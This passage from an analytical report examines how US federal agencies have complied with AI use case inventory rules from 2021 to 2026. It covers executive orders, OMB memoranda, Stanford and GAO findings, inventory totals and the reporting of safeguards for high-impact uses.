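This could explain a slow start in early 2021, but it less persuasively explains why inventories were missing in late 2022. The Biden administration had kept the order, and the CIO Council had issued its instructions nine months into the new presidency, so agencies had good reason by then to think the requirement would last.

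Agencies did worse on the AI in Government Act, a statute that a new president cannot cancel, than on the executive orders. If they were mainly worried about how long the rules would last, they should have done better on the Act. The comparison is rough, because the Act had only six requirements and two offices accounted for most of the failures, but it gives little support to the idea that the timing of the order was the main problem.

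### Budgets and incentives

Agencies may also report more when it helps them. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that NOAA's long list may have helped show the public why the agency needed more money for AI, which it received.

The timing makes this doubtful. Their evidence for the funding is a news report from early August 2022 on a Senate climate deal. The web address of Commerce's inventory suggests the department uploaded the file in September, although an earlier version may have existed. A simpler explanation is that NOAA uses a lot of AI for weather and wildlife and has little reason to keep it secret. GAO's figures fit either explanation. NASA and Commerce, which both have large scientific programs, reported the most uses, but both included research projects and duplicates, which could reflect enthusiasm or carelessness.

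The lack of consequences for noncompliance is a more plausible incentive problem. Lawrence and colleagues cite research suggesting that agencies with many tasks and many overseers may neglect duties that nobody enforces. GAO can recommend changes but cannot compel them, and its experience after 2023 fits this explanation. Most of the 15 agencies with flawed inventories agreed to correct them, but eight months after the audit GAO had not accepted any correction as complete.

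None of the reasons agencies gave GAO amounts to a refusal to follow the order. Lawrence and colleagues also cite research on front-line officials which found that policies fail more often from a lack of capacity than from ideological opposition, but that research was not about AI inventories. If capacity is to blame, the researchers recommend that Congress pay for more technical expertise. Clearer definitions and a requirement that agencies with no AI say so would cost very little, and would help whether the cause is a lack of capacity or opposition to the policy.

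## Agency responses, new rules and later inventories

More agencies posted inventories in 2023. In a note to the 2023 conference paper, Lawrence and colleagues list the Interior and Transportation Departments among those that had posted an inventory or an explanation since the white paper came out. FedScoop's 2023 article *The government is struggling to track its AI. And that’s a problem* reported that the Education Department finished its first inventory in February 2023 and that the Office of Personnel Management seemed to have none from before 2023. In a notice dated May 2023, the Small Business Administration said it had checked its information systems and found no AI uses.

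The white paper may have prompted some of this, but the timing doesn't prove it. Agencies already had to produce a new inventory every year, and the Advancing American AI Act became law three days after the white paper appeared. GAO was already auditing the large agencies. Reporters were also asking questions, and the National Archives did not announce that it would post its inventory until FedScoop asked about the requirement. An inventory can also be older than its listing on the government's central list. NASA's first inventory is dated October 2022, two months before the white paper, but the central list on AI.gov seems not to have included NASA until August 2023.

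### What agencies and OMB told FedScoop

The Labor Department found most of the AI uses on its list through its AI Center of Excellence, while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the General Services Administration and the Education Department asked their offices to send in examples. The Small Business Administration left out a tool for vetting loan applications that it had described on its own website, explaining that it had first looked at AI that supported internal efficiency. EPA left out several projects because they were "still in development", although the order covers planned uses. The Transportation Department deleted an entry about air traffic staff using ChatGPT to write code after FedScoop asked about it, and said it had listed the use in error.

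Smaller agencies were further behind, according to FedScoop's *OMB acknowledges issues with process for inventorying AI use cases*. In August 2023 the Selective Service System was still working on its first inventory. The Tennessee Valley Authority had a list but was reviewing it for security, and had not yet named a responsible AI official. The Federal Housing Finance Agency had uploaded its inventory to MAX, the site for federal staff, but had not posted a public version, so a search of public websites would not have found it.

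An OMB spokesperson told FedScoop that an agency without AI had to post a statement saying so. This addressed one of the Stanford researchers' main complaints, but it came nine months after their search, so it can't be used to fault an agency that posted nothing in 2022.

The spokesperson also described 2023 as the first year in which small agencies had to take part. Most of the parent agencies that Lawrence and colleagues counted as lacking inventories in 2022 were outside the CFO Act group, and many were small. If OMB did not expect inventories from small agencies that year, those agencies were not late by OMB's standards. But the order has no grace period for small agencies, so the researchers' count is a fair reading of its text.

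### What OMB required from 2024

OMB's director, Shalanda Young, issued the overdue memorandum on agency use of AI on March 28, 2024. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young 2024), usually called M-24-10, gave agencies binding rules.

M-24-10 covered independent regulators, which Executive Order 13960 exempts. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies still did not have to list their AI uses individually. Agencies had to publish totals for the uses they left off the list, including how many affected people's rights or safety.

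Each agency had 60 days to name a chief AI officer, who was primarily responsible for carrying out the memorandum. The officer's duties included creating and maintaining the agency's AI inventory. At CFO Act agencies, the officer had to hold a senior executive post or its equivalent, and the agency had to set up a board of senior officials to oversee AI.

The memorandum created two categories of riskier AI, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", and listed kinds of AI that agencies should presume belong in each. Agencies had to follow minimum safeguards when using such AI or stop using it. Starting in 2024, they also had to identify these uses in their inventories, describe the risks and explain how they were managing them. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), dated August 14, set out the details, and agencies had until December 16 to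 submit their inventories.

The memorandum also gave agencies 180 days to produce the plans required by section 104 of the AI in Government Act, now called compliance plans. Agencies without AI had the same deadline for their written determinations. Agencies had to produce a new plan or determination every two years until 2036.

Lawrence and colleagues had recommended that the rules specify which agencies and sub-agencies must comply, what counts as AI and how to interpret a non-response. OMB mostly settled which agencies must comply, though it defined them by reference to a statute instead of listing them by name. It did less to specify which sub-agencies must comply. Its 2024 table has one row for the Justice Department and none for the FBI. Its 2025 form has a field for the bureau responsible for each use, but a bureau with no entries still does not have to explain why.

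Clearer rules in 2024 kept research off the inventories unless the agency was already using it to control or significantly influence decisions about individuals, or had an approved agreement to put it into operation. The broad statutory definition of AI still applied.

An agency without AI now had to post a determination saying so. OMB also told agencies to publish their inventories at a standard web address, which made a missing inventory much easier to notice.

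### Stanford's follow-up study

In January 2025 a Stanford team that again included Daniel Ho published a study of the new requirements, *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025). The team examined chief AI officers, compliance plans and agencies' budget requests. They searched for public evidence on 266 agencies up to October 20, 2024, and interviewed several of the officers. They did not repeat the 2022 count of inventories, and their search ended before the 2024 inventories were due.

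A later review found large improvements at the biggest agencies. All 24 CFO Act agencies had publicly named a chief AI officer, as had 9 of the 11 other agencies with at least 1,000 employees. Of these 35 agencies, 30 (86 percent) had posted either a compliance plan or a determination that they did not use AI. Nineteen of the CFO Act agencies posted their plans by the deadline, and the other five did so within several weeks.

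Wang and colleagues contrast the 86 percent with the 12 percent of agencies that had published Agency AI Plans by 2022. Publication improved, but by less than this comparison suggests. Agency AI Plans covered regulation of private AI, and the 12 percent came from a group in which nearly half the agencies were independent regulators. Of all 266 agencies, 55 (21 percent) had posted a plan or a determination. Among the 231 agencies outside the 35 large ones, the figures were 25 for plans and determinations (11 percent) and 47 for chief AI officers (20 percent). Some of those 231 may have published documents that the researchers could not find, but small agencies were clearly much less visible than large ones, as in 2022.

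Of the 42 agencies that filed an actual plan, 37 mentioned an internal body to govern AI, and 28 described barriers to using AI responsibly, most commonly a lack of resources, staff and technical infrastructure. Twenty-five were developing guidance on generative AI, but only nine explained how they were putting safeguards for it into practice.

Of the 80 new officers that the researchers identified, 89 percent already held another post, such as chief information officer, and only one agency had appointed somebody from outside government. About two thirds of agencies had not specifically requested money for AI in their budget proposals for 2025. Excluding the Defense Department, which proposed $435 million, the agencies that did request money sought an average of $270,000 to support the officer's work. Agencies could therefore name an official at little cost, and high compliance with that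 requirement is weak evidence that they had enough people to do the work.

### What the Trump administration revoked and kept

President Trump revoked the Biden AI order in January 2025, but this did not cancel what agencies had already done under it, according to *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* from Brookings, a Washington think tank. A new order, Executive Order 14179, started a review of the Biden policies. On April 3, 2025, OMB's new director, Russell Vought, rescinded M-24-10 and replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*.

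The new memorandum, M-25-21, puts more emphasis on adopting AI quickly and buying American products, but it keeps most of the earlier system. It covers independent regulators and requires chief AI officers, compliance plans, annual inventories and minimum safeguards for risky uses. The Federal Reserve Board, for example, cites M-25-21 as a basis for its *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026).

M-25-21 merges the two Biden categories into one called "high-impact". It covers AI whose output is "a principal basis for decisions or actions with legal, material, binding, or significant effect", according to the definition quoted in *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* (2025) by the law firm Winston & Strawn. The examples still include biometric identification, medical devices and critical infrastructure, but FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*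 points out that they no longer include election integrity or copying a person's voice or likeness without consent.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put safeguards in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system if the safeguard would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must then tell OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

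OMB also revised the inventory form for 2025. FedScoop describes the new form as slimmer than the 2024 version, but it still has 23 general fields, compared with the five required in the CIO Council's original template. The 23 fields include the problem the AI should solve, its outputs, the vendor, the data behind it and any use of demographic variables. The form has nine more fields for deployed high-impact uses, covering safeguards such as testing, independent review, monitoring and appeals.

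The 2025 instructions cleared up some older problems too:

- When in doubt, agencies should include a use.
- An agency can report 20 common kinds of use, such as drafting documents or transcribing meetings, together instead of one by one.
- A use that the agency has dropped must appear as "retired" in the next inventory before it can disappear. This addresses a real problem, since the FBI's use of Amazon's Rekognition software was in the Justice Department's 2023 inventory but not its 2024 one.
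- An agency without AI must notify OMB and post a notice at the standard web address.
- An agency can withhold information that the law protects, but not because it is embarrassing or because the system is only for internal use.

The last rule partly addresses a criticism that John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, made to FedScoop in 2023. He said that agencies interpreted the exemptions themselves and that the public had no easy way to test their decisions. The standard is now clearer, but OMB did not create a way for outsiders to challenge a withheld entry. The 2025 instructions also dropped the requirement to publish totals for unlisted uses.

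### The 2024 and 2025 inventories

OMB released a consolidated list for 2023. In December 2024, it published the next one on the code-sharing site GitHub for the first time, which made the data easier to use. The table shows how the totals have changed. Its last column gives rights-impacting and safety-impacting uses for 2024 and high-impact uses for 2025.

| Inventory | Agencies | AI uses | Higher-risk uses |
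|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21 | About 700 | Not required |
| 2024, on December 17, 2024 | 37 | 1,757 | 227 |
| 2024, on January 23, 2025 | 41 | 2,133 | 351 |
| 2025, in April 2026 | 41 | 3,611 | 445 |

The two rows for 2024 come from the December 2024 and January 2025 versions of OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*. The entire difference between them comes from the Justice, Education and Transportation Departments and the National Credit Union Administration, which had missed the first release. Justice added 240 uses, of which 124 were rights-impacting or safety-impacting. The December release had therefore left out more than a third of the government's known higher-risk uses.

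GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) still uses the earlier 2024 total, comparing 3,611 with 1,757 to report growth of 105 percent. Measured against the complete 2024 inventory, growth was 69 percent. GovExec also reports that 56 agencies made submissions in 2025, whereas Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 41 that documented uses. The other 15 might have submitted notices or only common commercial uses, but GovExec does not explain its figure.

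The 2024 file allows a fairly direct comparison with the Stanford count. In November 2022, 17 of the 22 CFO Act agencies subject to Executive Order 13960 had posted an inventory or a notice. By January 2025, 21 of the same 22 had listed actual uses, all except the Small Business Administration. HUD, which had long maintained that it had no AI, listed six uses. The file also included the National Archives and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, both missing in 2022, but not the Postal Service.

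It is much harder to tell whether the rest of the government complied, because the 2024 table includes only agencies with at least one use. It leaves out agencies that posted a no-AI notice as well as those that ignored the rule. The number of reporting agencies was 41 in both 2024 and 2025, but Brookings found that nine agencies reported for the first time in 2025, so at least nine from the 2024 list must have dropped out. Some may have had a good reason, such as closing.

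### Why a larger total is not better compliance

An inventory can grow because an agency uses more AI or interprets the rules differently, so growth clearly means better compliance only when the agency is reporting more of the AI it already had.

GAO counted 390 AI uses in NASA's reporting for fiscal year 2022, including some that were not public. NASA listed 18 in 2024 and 425 in 2025. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a NASA spokeswoman attributes the latest increase to reporting changes, including the addition of research and development, rather than a major change in how much AI the agency used. Without NASA, the government's total grew by about 51 percent, from 2,115 in 2024 to 3,186 in 2025.

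The total also includes a lot of AI that agencies are not using. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial website that reworks OMB's 2025 file, lists 1,479 uses in development, 440 pilots, 1,040 deployed systems and 314 retired ones. The other 338 have no stage given. An agency that correctly removes basic research or duplicates will have a shorter but more accurate list. Such removals may partly explain why the public total fell from GAO's count of 888 for 2022 to roughly 700 in the 2023 inventory.

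Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that the 2025 increase probably came from better reporting, new uses and NASA. That seems right, but the inventories don't show how much each contributed. Some agencies still don't give their uses permanent ID numbers, which makes it hard to follow a system from one year to the next.

### How many safeguard fields agencies filled in

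Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact AI uses in the 2025 inventory lacked at least some of the required information on safeguards.

The unofficial website gives a lower figure of about 71 percent. It counts blanks for each safeguard separately across all 445 high-impact uses, including those still in development, for which agencies did not have to fill in the fields. On appeals, for example, agencies reported an established process for 16 uses and one in progress for 78, marked 34 as not applicable and left 317 blank. The Brookings figure is therefore the better measure of compliance. Neither figure shows that the safeguards were missing, since an agency might have tested a system and left the field empty.

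Some agencies added information around the April 2026 deadline. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* covers 28 agencies that its reporters contacted. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in all nine fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, after moving four others back to development or retiring them. NASA said its single high-impact use had the right protections, but its inventory listed monitoring as in progress and the independent review as incomplete. The Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation Departments had posted no update and did not reply to FedScoop. Justice and Homeland Security together had 169 high-impact uses.

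An agency can also avoid the safeguards by deciding that a use is not high-impact. The Energy Department did this in April for two versions of Microsoft's Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and EPA did it for a records system. Among uses that Brookings could match across the two years, 175 kept their higher-risk label and 32 lost it, including nine that Justice used for law enforcement. In more than half of those cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

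Wirtschafter considers that test extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, argues that it is hard to apply because AI often informs a human who makes the final decision. This is a serious weakness, since officials can nearly always point to a human somewhere in the process. Still, reclassification is not necessarily evasion. A general office assistant like Copilot probably isn't high-impact, and eight uses were reclassified as high-impact. The 2025 form also has a separate answer for uses that OMB's rules presume to be high-impact but the agency has decided are not. Agencies chose it 110 times, so the public can at least see where they made that judgment.

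What counted as high-impact AI was still changing in August 2026. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) describes guidance in which the Office of Personnel Management advised agencies that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact.

### Late inventories and the 2026 round

OMB had planned for agencies to publish their 2025 inventories by December 2, 2025, but moved the date to January 28, 2026, after a 43-day government shutdown. The General Services Administration did not post an inventory when other agencies did. It had posted one by April, but that version did not sort uses by risk.

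The Small Business Administration published its inventory in March 2026, about two months late. In 2023 the agency had given notice that it had found no AI. That notice would have counted as an inventory under the method Lawrence and colleagues used for HUD, but GAO did not accept that the agency had published one before 2026.

In September 2026, the Small Business Administration's inspector general reported that the agency's new AI inventory had left out a pilot project to detect fraud in pandemic loans, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The inspector general considered the project high-impact because it could flag loans as fraudulent, but the agency's managers disagreed. The agency had also not yet convened its AI governance board. It accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to set up a process for collecting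 information about AI uses from across the agency.

OMB does not appear to have published instructions or deadlines for the 2026 inventories by early December 2026. Agencies may have received them anyway. OMB circulated the 2025 instructions internally in June of that year, and the public learned of them because FedScoop obtained a copy.
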